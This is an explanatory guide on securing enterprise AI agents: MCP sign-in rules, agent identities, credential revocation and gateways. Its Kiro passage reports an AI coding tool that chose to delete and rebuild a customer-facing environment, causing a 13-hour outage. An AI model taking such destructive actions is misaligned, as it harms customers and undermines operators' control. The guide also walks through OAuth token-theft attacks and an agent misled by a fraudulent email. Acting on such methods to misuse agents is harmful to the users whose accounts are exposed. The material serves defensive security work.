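In its AI Risk Management Framework, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) asks organisations to keep an inventory of their AI systems and have a way to deactivate them. The register and its off switch would meet both requests. Errico and colleagues find that the framework doesn't specifically address agents that choose tools as they run or move data between systems.

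NIST has begun work on this gap. In February 2026 it launched an initiative on standards for AI agents and published a concept paper on agents' identity and authorisation for public comment. The paper outlines a possible project and sets no requirements.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, includes attackers changing an agent's goal, abuse of identity and privileges, and unexpected code execution in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026). A reviewer could check each register entry against these risks. Checking for abuse of privileges, for example, would draw attention to the sales-operations agent's API key. The list is less precise about servers that turn harmful after approval. Shen and colleagues find that such servers fall under several of its categories.

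None of this guidance is legally binding on a private company by itself, but a contract can make it binding, for instance if a customer requires its suppliers to follow the NIST framework. A company can also seek certification under ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, or ISO/IEC 42001, for AI management, and must then meet the standard's requirements to keep its certificate. But Errico and colleagues found no specific controls for MCP in either standard, so a certificate doesn't show that anyone has reviewed a company's MCP servers. Data protection law is binding regardless. Where the GDPR applies, the invented company is responsible for protecting its customers' personal data even if the agent that leaks it was never in the register.

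## Controlling how agents sign in to MCP servers

IT staff have revoked the sales-operations agent's old mail grant, so the employee has to reconnect the agent to the mail provider's MCP server, this time with permission only to read mail and save drafts. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the July 2026 specification, sets out how the agent's client should do this. The rules build on OAuth, and most are meant to ensure that a token works at only one server and goes to the client the user approved.

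### One sign-in, step by step

1. The client sends the MCP server a request without a token. The server refuses it and points the client to a metadata document, usually adding the scopes that the client will need.
2. The document lists the authorization servers that can issue tokens for this MCP server. The client picks one and downloads its metadata, which includes an issuer identifier, a web address that serves as the authorization server's name.
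3. The client looks up or obtains a client ID, by which the authorization server will know it.
4. The client creates a random secret and computes a hash of it. It then opens the employee's browser at the authorization server with a request that contains the client ID, the hash, the scopes and the MCP server's address.
5. The employee signs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client with a one-time code and, if it follows the specification's recommendation, its issuer identifier.
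6. The client compares that identifier with the one from step 2. If they match, it sends the code, the original secret and the MCP server's address to the authorization server, which returns an access token and perhaps a refresh token.
7. The client includes the access token in every request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and that the authorization server issued it for this MCP server.

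The employee takes part only in step 5. Overnight, the agent uses its refresh token to get new access tokens, as it did before. The authorization server may decline to issue a refresh token, in which case the agent stops when its access token expires.

If the agent tries to send an email at 3 a.m. with a token that covers only drafts, the server should refuse and list the missing scope. The client should then request a new token with more scopes, which normally means another consent page. If nobody is there to approve it, the request fails, but the employee may find the page waiting in the morning and click through it. Clients should request their old scopes together with the new ones, so an agent's access tends to grow with each approval. IT staff therefore need to check the scopes as well as the names when they compare the mail provider's grants with the agent register.

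### Mandatory and optional parts

Each MCP server's operator decides whether to require sign-in at all. The mandatory rules in this table apply only to implementations that support it.

| Part of the specification | Status in July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Requiring sign-in | Optional |
| Publishing a document that lists the authorization servers | Mandatory for MCP servers |
| Sending the MCP server's address with each token request | Mandatory for clients |
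| Using the secret and hash | Mandatory for clients |
| Checking that a token is for this server | Mandatory for MCP servers |
| Returning the issuer identifier with the code | Recommended for authorization servers |
| Checking the issuer identifier when it is present | Mandatory for clients |
| Client ID metadata documents | Recommended |
| Dynamic client registration | Optional and deprecated |
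| Enterprise-Managed Authorization | Optional extension |

These rules don't cover local servers that exchange messages directly with the client. The specification says those servers should read credentials from their environment instead. The sales-operations agent's database server gets its API key this way, so none of the safeguards below protect that key.

Zhou and colleagues trace these rules from the first version of MCP in November 2024, which had no sign-in requirements for remote servers. The March 2025 version added OAuth 2.1. The June 2025 version added the metadata document and the checks that tie a token to one server, and the November 2025 version made client ID metadata documents the preferred way for clients to identify themselves. The July 2026 version added the issuer check in step 6. Authorization was optional in the June 2025 version (Model Context Protocol, 2025), although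 some accounts describe OAuth as compulsory for remote servers since that year.

### What each safeguard stops

The MCP server's address in steps 4 and 6 is a resource indicator. Suppose the employee adds a currency converter that runs on a stranger's remote server. The converter's metadata could list the mail provider's authorization server as its own. The client would then send the employee to the mail provider's real sign-in page, collect a token and hand it to the converter, whose operator could use it to read her mail. With a resource indicator, the client's request identifies the converter as the server the token is for, so the authorization server can refuse the request or issue a token that only the converter accepts.

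Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) acknowledges that this works only if the authorization server supports resource indicators. Clients must send them even if it doesn't. If the authorization server ignores the indicator, the remaining protection is that the mail server must reject any token it can't confirm was meant for it.

The use of a secret and its hash in steps 4 and 6 is called PKCE (Proof Key for Code Exchange). The one-time code travels through the browser, where another program on the workstation might intercept it. That program can't exchange the code without the secret, and it can't feasibly compute the secret from the hash. In a weaker form of PKCE, the client sends the secret itself in step 4, so anyone who sees both the secret and the code can use the code. MCP clients must use the hashed form whenever they can, and must stop if the authorization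 server's metadata doesn't list support for PKCE.

The issuer check prevents mix-up attacks on clients that use several authorization servers. An attacker who runs one of the servers redirects the employee's browser to a legitimate one, where she approves the request. The client treats the response as coming from the attacker's server, so it sends the legitimate server's code there. PKCE doesn't help, because the client sends the PKCE secret along with the code. Tigera's *MCP's Auth Hardening* explains that the attacker only needs the client to attribute a response to the wrong server.

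If the honest authorization server includes its issuer identifier, the client notices the mismatch and rejects the response. If it doesn't, the client may accept the response, because the attacker's metadata can omit any promise to send an identifier, and the rules then allow a response without one. The protection therefore depends on honest servers including the identifier, which is currently only recommended. A later version of the Model Context Protocol is expected to make it mandatory.

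An MCP server must also not pass the client's token on to another service. If the mail server needs to call the provider's internal mail system, it has to get a separate token. Otherwise the mail system would have to accept tokens meant for the MCP server, and anyone who stole one could use the mail system directly, bypassing any limits the MCP server imposes. Of the 119 servers that Zhou and colleagues tested, 81 sign in to another service on the user's behalf and so need a second token.

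These intermediaries can become confused deputies. An intermediary often has a single client ID at the other service, and that service may skip its consent page once a user has approved the ID. An attacker could then register a client with the intermediary, send a link to an employee who has already approved the ID, and receive an authorization code without her approving the attacker's client. The specification therefore requires the intermediary to ask the user to approve each dynamically registered client before sending her to the other service.

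Tokens that the agent has already stored are less protected. For clients without a secret, the authorization server has to replace the refresh token each time the client uses it. If a thief copies the token of an agent that refreshes every hour, the copy normally stops working within the hour. If the thief uses the copy first, the agent's own token fails, which at least gives someone a reason to investigate.

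### Knowing which client is calling

Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026) gives three ways to obtain the client ID in step 3. In the oldest, a person registers the client with the authorization server in advance. The employee did this when she registered her script with the mail provider and typed "Test app" as its name. This method suits a company with a few known agents, but according to *Client Registration*, it is impossible for every client to register with every authorization server.

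Dynamic client registration removed the manual work. The client sends its name and its return address (where the browser should deliver the code), and the authorization server immediately creates an ID. But nobody checks the name, so an attacker can register a client called "Claude" whose return address is the attacker's own website. Each installation may also get its own ID, so the authorization server's list can fill with hundreds of entries that have the same name and no proven connection to the product.

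A client ID metadata document solves part of this problem. The client's ID is the web address of a short document on the developer's domain, which lists the client's name and permitted return addresses. The authorization server downloads the document, confirms that it contains the same ID and checks that the return address in the request is on the list. An attacker can't use Anthropic's ID to have codes sent to his own website, because he can't edit a document on Anthropic's domain.

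The ID is also the same at every authorization server, so a company can search for it in the logs of several services. An authorization server can restrict access to chosen domains. WorkOS points out in *Enterprise-managed auth is GA* (2026) that a company can't write a policy about a client whose identity nobody has vetted. WorkOS sells sign-in software, but this is true whichever product a company uses.

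The document identifies a product, not a particular agent. If 300 employees use the same code editor, all 300 copies have the same client ID. The user's name on each token distinguishes one employee from another, but not two agents that one employee runs in that editor.

Programs on a computer are also open to impersonation because their return address is usually on the computer itself. Malicious software there can claim the editor's client ID and wait for the code at the same kind of address. Model Context Protocol acknowledges that the documents can't prevent this by themselves. Authorization servers must show the host name of the return address on the consent page and should add a warning for local addresses. An attacker can also publish a document on his own domain and put "Claude" in the name field, which will fool anyone who reads only the name.

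The invented company could publish a separate document on its own domain for each agent in its register. If the mail provider accepted these documents, the provider's logs would show an address on the company's domain that identified one agent, instead of "Test app".

### Enterprise-Managed Authorization

In an ordinary sign-in, each employee decides which clients may use which MCP servers. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an official extension to MCP, gives that decision to the company's identity provider. Parecki (2025), in *Enable enterprise IdP policy controls during MCP OAuth flows*, proposed it in June 2025, and it became stable in June 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* describes the exchange:

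1. The employee signs in to the MCP client through the identity provider, which gives the client a signed statement of who she is.
2. The client returns the statement to the identity provider and asks for access to a particular MCP server.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy, such as which groups may use that server. If the policy allows it, the identity provider issues a signed assertion known as an ID-JAG (Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant).
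4. The client sends the ID-JAG to the MCP server's authorization server, which checks it and returns an access token.

The authorization server must restrict whose assertions it accepts, because anyone can set up an identity provider that signs assertions about anyone. Anthropic tells operators to tie each customer to one trusted issuer and to compare the issuer's whole address. Operators also have to check that the assertion is meant for their server and the client presenting it, hasn't expired, and hasn't been used before. Matching users by email alone is risky, since whoever runs an identity provider can put any email address in the assertion.

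Suppose 500 of the invented company's staff each use one client with 12 MCP servers. Ordinary sign-in requires 500 × 12 = 6,000 consent screens. At half a minute each, they take 50 hours, and a second client would double that. With the extension, administrators set up the 12 servers, and each person signs in to the client once and sees none of these screens.

The greater benefit is that the company can refuse access centrally. If only the sales group may use the customer database, a receptionist's client gets an error from the identity provider instead of a token for the database. In the ordinary flow, the company would discover the receptionist's access only afterwards, in the database's own list of grants. Deciding centrally also gives the company one record of who received access to what.

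A refusal blocks only access that goes through the identity provider. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, administrators can require sign-in through the identity provider for each server they connect to Claude, which stops staff from linking personal accounts. That setting doesn't apply to a home-made script, which could still use the ordinary sign-in flow if the MCP server allows it. WorkOS expects servers to support both flows for a while, so IT staff still need to search for OAuth grants.

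Access tokens that a server has already issued stay valid after revocation, according to Anthropic's instructions to server operators, although Model Context Protocol describes revocation as "taking effect immediately across all MCP clients". If tokens last an hour, someone who leaves the company at noon could keep access until 1 p.m. Short lifetimes cause staff little inconvenience, because the client can get a new assertion without asking the user.

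That convenience requires another stored credential. Anthropic's *Enterprise Managed Auth for connectors* explains that, in the beta version, Claude keeps a long-lived refresh token from the identity provider and uses it to request new assertions. For the 500 staff, up to 6,000 refresh tokens from separate services become 500 from one provider. The company can revoke them in one place, but each may give access to all 12 servers.

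Removing the consent screens also creates a security risk. An employee who connects servers one at a time might choose three of the 12. With automatic setup, her agent may have all 12 available on the first day, and an attacker could try to misuse any of them through a malicious email. Administrators can limit this risk by enabling servers for particular groups instead of the whole company.

### Current support

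Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026), the launch announcement, and WorkOS's account from August give the most complete picture of support.

| Role | Products that support the extension |
|---|---|
| Identity providers | Okta, under the name Cross App Access |
| Clients | Claude, Claude Code and Cowork; Visual Studio Code (in preview); Archestra.AI |
| Servers | Asana, Atlassian, Canva, Datadog, Figma, Granola, Linear, Notion, Slack and Supabase |

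Claude's version became generally available on 24 August 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Extension Support Matrix* shows a tick for the extension only beside Archestra.AI. Volunteers maintain the table, and it has no tick for Claude or Visual Studio Code, so a missing tick is weak evidence that another client lacks support.

The only alternative for a company without Okta is to have Anthropic issue the assertions for its Claude users, a feature still in beta. These assertions confirm that someone belongs to the company's Claude organisation, but they contain no information about groups, so the MCP server can't use them to tell sales staff from receptionists.

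The sales-operations agent could use the extension only if the script and the mail provider both supported the exchange. An administrator would also have to enter the script's client ID in the identity provider, because each assertion names the client it is for. Dynamic registration doesn't work here because it creates an ID that the identity provider has no record of.

### How well servers follow the rules

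Zhou and colleagues tested the sign-in process of 119 remote MCP servers for their May 2026 study and found at least one flaw in every server. They connected to each with Visual Studio Code, recorded the traffic and looked for missing protections. They then altered the requests, for example by substituting another return address or removing the PKCE hash, and checked every apparent flaw by hand.

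| Flaw | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Dynamic registration accepts any return address | 114 (96%) |
| Sign-in works without PKCE or with its weaker form | 81 (68%) |
| Consent page doesn't show the return address | 72 (61%) |
| Server accepts a return address other than the registered one | 28 (24%) |
| Server accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 (10%) |
| PKCE is missing when the MCP server signs in to another service | 12 (10%) |
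| One-time code works more than once | 6 (5%) |

The paper gives a total of 325 flaws, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335, so at least one number is slightly wrong.

One of the servers gave coding agents access to a company's error-monitoring data. An attacker could register a client there with his own website as the return address, then send an employee a sign-in link. If she approved the request, the authorization code would go to his website, and he could exchange it for a token to her account. PKCE wouldn't stop this, because the attacker starts the sign-in and so knows the secret that PKCE checks. A consent page that displayed his website's name would give her a chance to notice the attack.

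The sample probably makes servers look less secure than they are on average. Of 2,428 servers with OAuth, Zhou and colleagues considered only the 1,118 that advertised dynamic registration, then excluded most of those as duplicates or impossible to test. The untestable servers included 316 behind strict company access controls, and these servers may well be more secure. It is also debatable whether accepting any return address is a flaw in the server or just how open registration works.

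The PKCE result is harder to excuse. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of OAuth in general, in which removing or weakening PKCE worked against 43% of the providers that supported it. The rate for MCP servers was higher, at 68%, though the two samples differ. Requiring clients to use PKCE doesn't solve the problem, because an attacker can send a request without it. The authorization server has to refuse such requests.

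All these tests predate the July 2026 specification. Newer development kits should help with some rules, and the Model Context Protocol project reports that its Ruby kit passes every conformance test for the new version. But a kit for building MCP servers can't fix the authorization server, which is often a separate product and has most of the flaws in the table.

The choice of hosting platform may matter more than how careful individual developers are. *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem* (2026) found that none of the servers on Smithery, a hosting platform that puts its own sign-in system in front of them, allowed access without authentication. Among servers hosted elsewhere, 35% did. That percentage is very uncertain because it represents only seven servers, which implies a sample of about 20. Smithery's sign-in system is still a convincing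 explanation for the difference, because it gives developers authentication without their having to build it.

### Valid tokens and remaining API keys

A correct sign-in establishes that a client may use a server within certain scopes, but not that a particular call is a good idea. If the sales-operations agent follows a fraudulent email and puts a 40% discount in a draft quote, the mail server still receives a valid token with the right scope and saves the draft. *MCP Auth vs Tool-Call Authorization After the 2026-07-28 Spec* argues that each action must also pass a separate policy check before it goes ahead. That check could run in a gateway, which can also sign in on the agent's behalf so that the agent never holds the token.

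The mail provider's log still lists the employee as the person who saved the draft. OAuth has a form of token exchange that can record both the user and the agent, but ordinary MCP sign-in doesn't require it.

Many servers still use API keys or other fixed tokens instead of OAuth. These are simple to set up for one user, but they don't come with a consent page and usually don't identify the agent using them.

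The sales-operations agent will have both kinds of credential even after its review. Its mail token expires within about an hour and works at only one server. Its new database key gives read-only access, but it is stored in the local server's environment, where other programs under the employee's account may be able to read it. Anyone who copies the key can use it from any computer until IT staff revoke it, unless the supplier lets staff set an expiry date or restrict the key to the office's internet address.

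## Giving agents their own identities and cutting them off

If the sales-operations agent had its own identity, IT staff could use the mail provider's log to tell its drafts from the employee's, and they could switch off the agent without locking her out.

### Whose name the agent works under

An agent can use its user's login, share a service account with other programs, or have its own identity and act for a named user.

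| Arrangement | What the log shows | What the agent can reach | When the user leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrowed login | Only the user | Whatever the user's password or token covers | Disabling her account stops new tokens, and the agent's work stops too |
| Shared service account | Only the account | Everything the account can reach, whoever made the request | Nothing changes until someone replaces the account's secret |
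| Own identity, acting for a user | The agent and the user | Only what both may do, if the authorization server enforces both limits | Her delegation ends, and the agent can get a new owner |

The first two arrangements are common because they need no new setup. In a survey cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treated agents as independent identities, and 45.6% ran them on shared API keys. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a paper for the OpenID Foundation, a sign-in standards body, recommends replacing borrowed logins with explicit delegation because nobody can hold the right party to account when an agent looks exactly like its user.

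A shared service account can also give people access they shouldn't have. Suppose a receptionist asks an agent for a list of customers, and the agent's service account can read the whole database. The database returns the list because the account is valid, although it would have refused a direct request from the receptionist. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (Kumar, Wang and Manoharan, 2026) describes a system that prevents this by checking whether the person who made the request may use the service account before it uses the account's credential. The system also records the names of both the person and the account.

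One agent may need to act for an employee in some systems and in its own name in others. The sales-operations agent should act for the employee when it uses her mailbox, and it should lose that access when she leaves. Because the customer database belongs to the company, the agent could read it in its own name and keep working under a new owner.

### The Kiro outage

An outage at Amazon's cloud division, AWS, shows the risk of giving an agent a person's access. In mid-December 2025, engineers let Amazon's AI coding tool Kiro change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to delete and rebuild the system's environment, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises the Financial Times's February 2026 report on the outage.

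The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineers who ran them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need a second person's approval for the change, which AWS would normally require.

Amazon blames user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It describes the event as extremely limited. The outage was confined to one of 39 regions and to Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. No customers contacted Amazon about it. Amazon also told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts, unless someone changes that setting.

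The newspaper reported a second outage involving another of Amazon's AI tools. Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false, but The Decoder also quotes the company as saying that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service". That wording suggests something happened, though perhaps only to an internal system.

The two accounts of the December outage differ on whether the AI was to blame, but both describe access that was too broad. A separate identity for Kiro would have helped only if its permissions had been narrower than the engineer's. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, so a second person has a chance to stop a deletion proposed by an engineer or an agent.

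### A token that names the user and the agent

OAuth token exchange lets a client trade one token for another that suits a particular service. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues), the standard that defines it, distinguishes impersonation, where the service can't tell the agent from the user, from delegation, where the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows whom the agent represents.

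For the sales-operations agent, delegation could work like this:

1. The agent sends the authorization server a token that represents the employee (the subject token) and another that represents itself (the actor token). It also names the service and scopes it wants.
2. The authorization server checks both tokens and the company's policy.
3. The server returns a new access token for that service.

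The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.company.example",
  "aud": "https://mail.company.example",
  "sub": "sales.employee@company.example",
  "act": { "sub": "quote-agent" },
  "scope": "mail.read drafts.write",
  "exp": 1796443200
}
```

Here "sub" names the employee and "act" names the agent. The other fields give the issuer, the service that should accept the token, the scopes and the expiry time, which is 4 a.m. UTC on 5 December 2026. The mail service can record both names and apply rules to the agent alone, such as never letting it send mail even if the employee may.

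The standard doesn't require the authorization server to name the agent. It also lets the server accept exchange requests from clients that don't identify themselves, but then anyone with a stolen token can trade it for others. A user's token can include a "may_act" field that lists who may act for the user, and the server can check this field before allowing an exchange.

An exchanged token has no lasting link to the tokens that produced it, so it may still work until it expires even if IT staff revoke the employee's original token. Exchanged tokens should therefore be short-lived. The one in Jones and colleagues' main example lasts one minute.

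Products also identify agents in different ways. Access tokens from Microsoft's identity provider, Entra ID, identify the user in a field called "oid" and the agent in "azp" or "appid". According to Microsoft, a separate field contains the number 11 to show that the actor is an agent. Microsoft's list of fields doesn't include "act", so a log search for "act" would miss these agents. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes a common format because the existing standards don't define a consistent one, but it is an early draft by one person.

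### Keeping secrets away from the agent

The agent in this exchange still has to prove its identity. If it uses a password stored in a configuration file, anyone who copies the file can impersonate it. Workload identity removes the stored password by having trusted software confirm the identity of a running program.

The best-known standard for giving agents their own identities is SPIFFE, and a program called SPIRE implements it. When an agent starts, SPIRE checks properties of its process, such as which machine it runs on. If the properties match a registered entry, SPIRE issues a short-lived certificate or signed token, which the agent presents to other services. The agent gets a replacement before the old one expires, so it never needs a permanent secret.

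Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature part of agent identity, but it establishes only which process is running, not what the process will do. The check can also be too coarse on an office workstation. If SPIRE checks only the user account and the program file, it can't distinguish the agent from any other Python script the employee runs. A dedicated server account for the agent would make the check more useful.

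Sender-constrained tokens protect against a different kind of theft, in which someone copies an access token. In one common version, DPoP, the token contains a fingerprint of the agent's public key. For each request, the agent signs a short statement with the matching private key, and the service checks the signature against the fingerprint. A thief who has only the token can't produce the signature. Malicious software on the agent's machine may still be able to use the key there, even if a security chip prevents it from copying the key.

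A broker goes further by keeping the service's tokens and keys off the agent's machine. In the system that Kumar and colleagues describe, a user signs in and the broker stores the resulting token. The agent receives only a session handle, a string that identifies the stored token. It sends the handle with each call, and the broker attaches the token, refreshing it if necessary. For services that use API keys, administrators load the keys into the broker in advance.

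Someone who steals the handle may be able to make calls through the broker until IT staff cancel the handle, but can't take the token and use it elsewhere. When an employee leaves, the company can cut off her agents in one place instead of contacting the team behind each MCP server.

The main drawback is that the broker becomes a very attractive target, as Drift's store of customer tokens did. Kumar and colleagues' system runs in production in front of dozens of MCP servers, but the paper reports no tests of how well it resists attack or how fast it cuts off access. The system's service accounts also sign in by sending a password directly, a method that OAuth 2.1 drops.

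### Agent identities in Microsoft's, Okta's and AWS's products

Microsoft Entra Agent ID had reached general availability by 1 May 2026, according to Microsoft's *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026). It has several kinds of account:

- A **blueprint** is a template for a group of agents. It holds the credentials with which they sign in.
- An **agent identity** is the account of one agent. It has permissions but no credentials of its own.
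- An **agent's user account** is an optional extra that behaves much like a staff account.

When an agent signs in, its blueprint first uses the blueprint's credential to get a token for the agent. The agent then exchanges that token for an access token to the service it needs. The agent can act in its own name, through its user account or on behalf of a person. Microsoft's *Agent OAuth flows* allows refresh tokens for background work on someone's behalf, so an agent can continue overnight.

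Each agent identity must have at least one sponsor, a person or group responsible for its purpose and for deciding whether to keep it. If a sponsor leaves the company, Entra passes the role to the sponsor's manager, according to Microsoft. This prevents cases like the sales-lead tool, which was still running months after its owner left, but the new sponsor may know nothing about the agent.

Sign-in logs have a filter for agents, but audit logs list an agent's actions as those of an ordinary application or user, according to Microsoft. An analyst has to match the two logs to find out which audit entries belong to agents. Agents from earlier versions of Copilot Studio and Azure AI Foundry may not have agent identities, according to Microsoft's *Disable agent identities in your tenant*, so a search for agent identities can miss them.

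The security company Compass Security tested the product for about two weeks. Compass Security's *Entra Agent ID from a Security Perspective* (2026) reports several weaknesses:

- Anyone who obtains a blueprint's credential may be able to sign in as every agent under it. The blueprint can also always create new agents, even when the administrator's list of permissions doesn't show this.
- Microsoft blocks some powerful permissions for agents, but only 97 of the 1,041 that Compass tried to assign. One blocked permission had a close substitute that was still available and also allowed an agent to add credentials to other applications.
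- Agents can inherit permissions from the blueprint. These don't appear on the agent's own record, so a reviewer who checks only that record will underestimate its access.

The number of blocked permissions, 97, doesn't measure safety on its own, since most of the other 944 may be harmless. However, Compass classified six of the allowed permissions for Microsoft Graph, the main interface to Microsoft 365 data, as dangerous. The finding about blueprints has a clearer practical consequence, since a single theft could expose 40 agents if the invented company puts them all under one blueprint. Agents with access to customer records should therefore have a separate one.

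A supplier can also keep a blueprint in its own Entra system and use it to run agents in a customer's system. The supplier then controls the credential, and the customer has to trust the supplier to protect it.

Okta and AWS offer overlapping products. Okta lets a company register agents in the same directory as its staff, with a human owner for each. Its Auth0 service includes Token Vault, which stores users' tokens for outside services and gives an application an access token when it needs one. AWS's AgentCore Identity gives each agent a workload identity and has a similar vault for OAuth tokens and API keys. Both vaults broker stored credentials, but the agent's code may still receive an access token or key when it makes a call. Compass tested only Microsoft's product, so its results don't show whether either alternative is safer.

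### The cut-off procedure

Suppose the sales-operations agent now has its own identity, and the employee resigns. If nobody wants to take over the agent, IT staff should go through these steps:

1. **Disable the identity.** This stops the agent from getting new tokens through the identity provider. If someone may have stolen the blueprint's credential, they should disable the blueprint, because disabling one agent leaves the others available to the thief.
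2. **Revoke refresh tokens.** They need to do this at every authorization server that issued one, including any that the company's identity provider doesn't control.
3. **Rotate API keys.** Other programs that share a key need a new one before the old one stops working. Staff then have to revoke the old key, because creating a new one doesn't necessarily disable it.
4. **Stop running jobs.** They delete the scheduled job and end any agent or local MCP server that is still running. Deleting the schedule alone prevents the next run but doesn't interrupt the current one. They also cancel any open tasks with the supplier's agent.
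5. **Check delegated access.** They look for tokens that the agent obtained through exchange, access it passed to other agents, and scripts with copies of its credentials. They also end its sessions in individual applications, since Microsoft warns that Entra can't directly revoke a session that an application issued.

This order suits a planned departure. If the agent is deleting records, someone should stop the process first and then complete the remaining steps.

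Afterwards, IT staff should try each old credential from an isolated machine and confirm that the service rejects it. They should also watch the logs for further attempts, which would suggest that somebody has a copy.

The company needs to rehearse all this before an emergency. Binance had to devise its revocation procedures during the theft. Even finding the right administrator can take time. Microsoft lists Cloud Application Administrator among the roles that can manage agent identities, but in Compass Security's tests, this role couldn't control the agent objects.

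Deleting an identity is a poor substitute for disabling it. After someone deletes a blueprint, Microsoft may take hours or days to clean up the agent identities under it. Any associated user accounts can't sign in, but they stay in the directory until someone removes them, which makes the list of accounts harder to check.

### How long access lasts after a departure

If an employee leaves and someone has a copy of everything the employee's agent stored, the remaining exposure depends on which credentials IT staff fail to revoke.

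A 60-minute access token that the agent obtained at 11:40 works until 12:40. Such a token can keep working for up to 60 minutes after she leaves, and the average is 30 minutes if she is equally likely to leave at any point in its life.

The refresh token has no such limit if each use extends its life. If IT staff revoke it at 9 a.m. on Monday, 69 hours after she left, an access token issued just before the revocation still lasts another hour, so the total exposure is up to 70 hours. Disabling her main account would usually end the exposure sooner, but not at a service where she has a separate account.

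If the company rotates its API keys every 90 days, the next rotation comes an average of 45 days after a departure at a random time. An agent that runs every hour could run 1,080 times in 45 days.

| Credential | Average exposure | Longest exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute access token | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| Refresh token that extends with use and that nobody revokes | No limit | No limit |
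| API key on a 90-day rotation | 45 days | 90 days |

These periods overlap, so access ends completely only when the longest one does. If IT staff revoke the refresh token immediately but leave the key active until its scheduled rotation, mail access ends within an hour, but database access lasts an average of 45 days. If the old key keeps working for a week after each rotation to give other programs time to switch, the average rises to 52 days. Revoking the key on the day she leaves is a small burden by comparison.

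### Why revocation can lag

Existing access tokens usually keep working after someone revokes the refresh token, because many of them contain all the information a service needs, along with the authorization server's signature. The service checks the signature and expiry time itself, without checking whether anyone has disabled the account. This is fast and works even if the authorization server is down, but the service doesn't detect the revocation.

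OAuth's token introspection lets a service check with the authorization server whether a token is still active. If the service checks on every call, a revocation takes effect almost at once, but each call needs an extra exchange of messages. *Token Theft in Microsoft Entra ID (Part 2 of 4)* (2026), by the German security company ERNW, explains that Microsoft rejected this method for Entra as too expensive at its scale. Microsoft also tried shorter token lifetimes but found that they made services less reliable without removing the risk.

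Entra's access tokens last about an hour by default, and ERNW says access can continue for up to 90 minutes after an administrator revokes a user's refresh tokens. The revocation may also need a few minutes to take effect. Agent tokens can have different lifetimes. One that Compass Security obtained lasted ten minutes, while a sample in Microsoft's documentation is valid for about eight hours. A company should check the expiry time in its own agents' tokens before estimating the delay.

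### Sharing security signals

The OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework lets systems send each other security events as they happen. Its Continuous Access Evaluation Profile covers changes that affect someone's current access. An identity provider can use these standards to notify a mail service that an administrator has disabled an account, and the service can then reject the account's tokens before they expire.

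Microsoft's version, continuous access evaluation, has been generally available since January 2022. It sends an event when, for example, an administrator disables a user, resets a password or revokes all of a user's refresh tokens. Access tokens can effectively be revoked for services that receive these events, although *Revoke Microsoft 365 Refresh Tokens* (2025), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, states that nobody can revoke Microsoft 365 access tokens. CISA's statement is a safe assumption for the many services that don't receive the events.

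ERNW requested access tokens for Microsoft's own services to measure how many support continuous access evaluation. It could read the tokens for 740 services, and only 33 of them, or 4.5%, had the mark that shows support. Azure's storage and key-management services didn't have it. Microsoft offers no public way for other companies to add support to their services, so the supplier of the invented company's customer database couldn't add it even if it wanted to.

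They also timed revocation at the four services that Microsoft's main documentation lists, with three measurements for each event:

| Service | Typical time until it rejected the token |
|---|---|
| SharePoint Online and Teams | 10 to 40 seconds |
| Exchange Online | Often up to 5 minutes |
| Microsoft Graph | A few seconds to several minutes |

Three measurements are too few for precise estimates, but even five minutes is a large improvement on an hour. When a user broke a rule about network location, all four services refused access immediately. The method clearly works, and its main weakness is that few services use it.

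It can also give a thief more time to use a stolen token that it fails to stop. Microsoft lets these tokens last up to 28 hours because it expects to cancel them when something goes wrong, so a thief who doesn't trigger a cancellation could use one for more than a day. Only seven of the 33 services in ERNW's sample issued such long tokens, and administrators can restore the normal lifetime by setting any value for how often users must sign in.

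The client chooses whether to request a token that supports early cancellation. Someone with a stolen refresh token can request an ordinary access token instead, unless the company has tied the refresh token to a device. Microsoft also does not list the removal of a role or group among the events that trigger early cancellation. If IT staff reduce an agent's permissions without disabling it, the old permissions may last until its current token expires.

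Those tests covered people's accounts, and the support for software is narrower. According to Microsoft's *Continuous access evaluation for workload identities*, it covers only requests to Microsoft Graph, and the application's developer has to opt in. It takes effect when someone disables or deletes the account, or when Microsoft detects a high risk. An agent with its own identity that connects directly to a service such as SharePoint Online, rather than through Graph, may therefore keep its access longer than a person would.

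## Routing tool calls through a gateway

A gateway is a service between agents and tools that checks, forwards and records each call. It can refuse a disabled agent's next call, even if the agent's access token hasn't expired. It can also enforce rules that a token's scopes are usually too coarse to express, such as a limit on how many customers an agent may look up in an hour.

### One call, step by step

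Before the sales-operations agent can use a gateway, the invented company has to move two things. The local database server goes from the employee's workstation to a machine that only the gateway can reach, and the read-only API key goes to the gateway. Suppose a customer then emails overnight to ask for a price. At 3 a.m. the agent looks up the customer's details:

1. The agent connects to the gateway with a short-lived token that names both the agent and the employee. The gateway checks the token and the agent's status in the register. If IT staff have disabled the agent, the call stops here.
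2. The agent's client asks for the list of tools. The mail and database servers offer 30 between them, but the gateway returns only the four that this agent may use.
3. The model picks the customer lookup and supplies a customer number. The gateway checks again that the agent may use this tool, because a model can name a tool that wasn't on its list. It then checks the inputs against the company's rules.
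4. The gateway adds the API key, which the agent never sees, and forwards the call to the database server.
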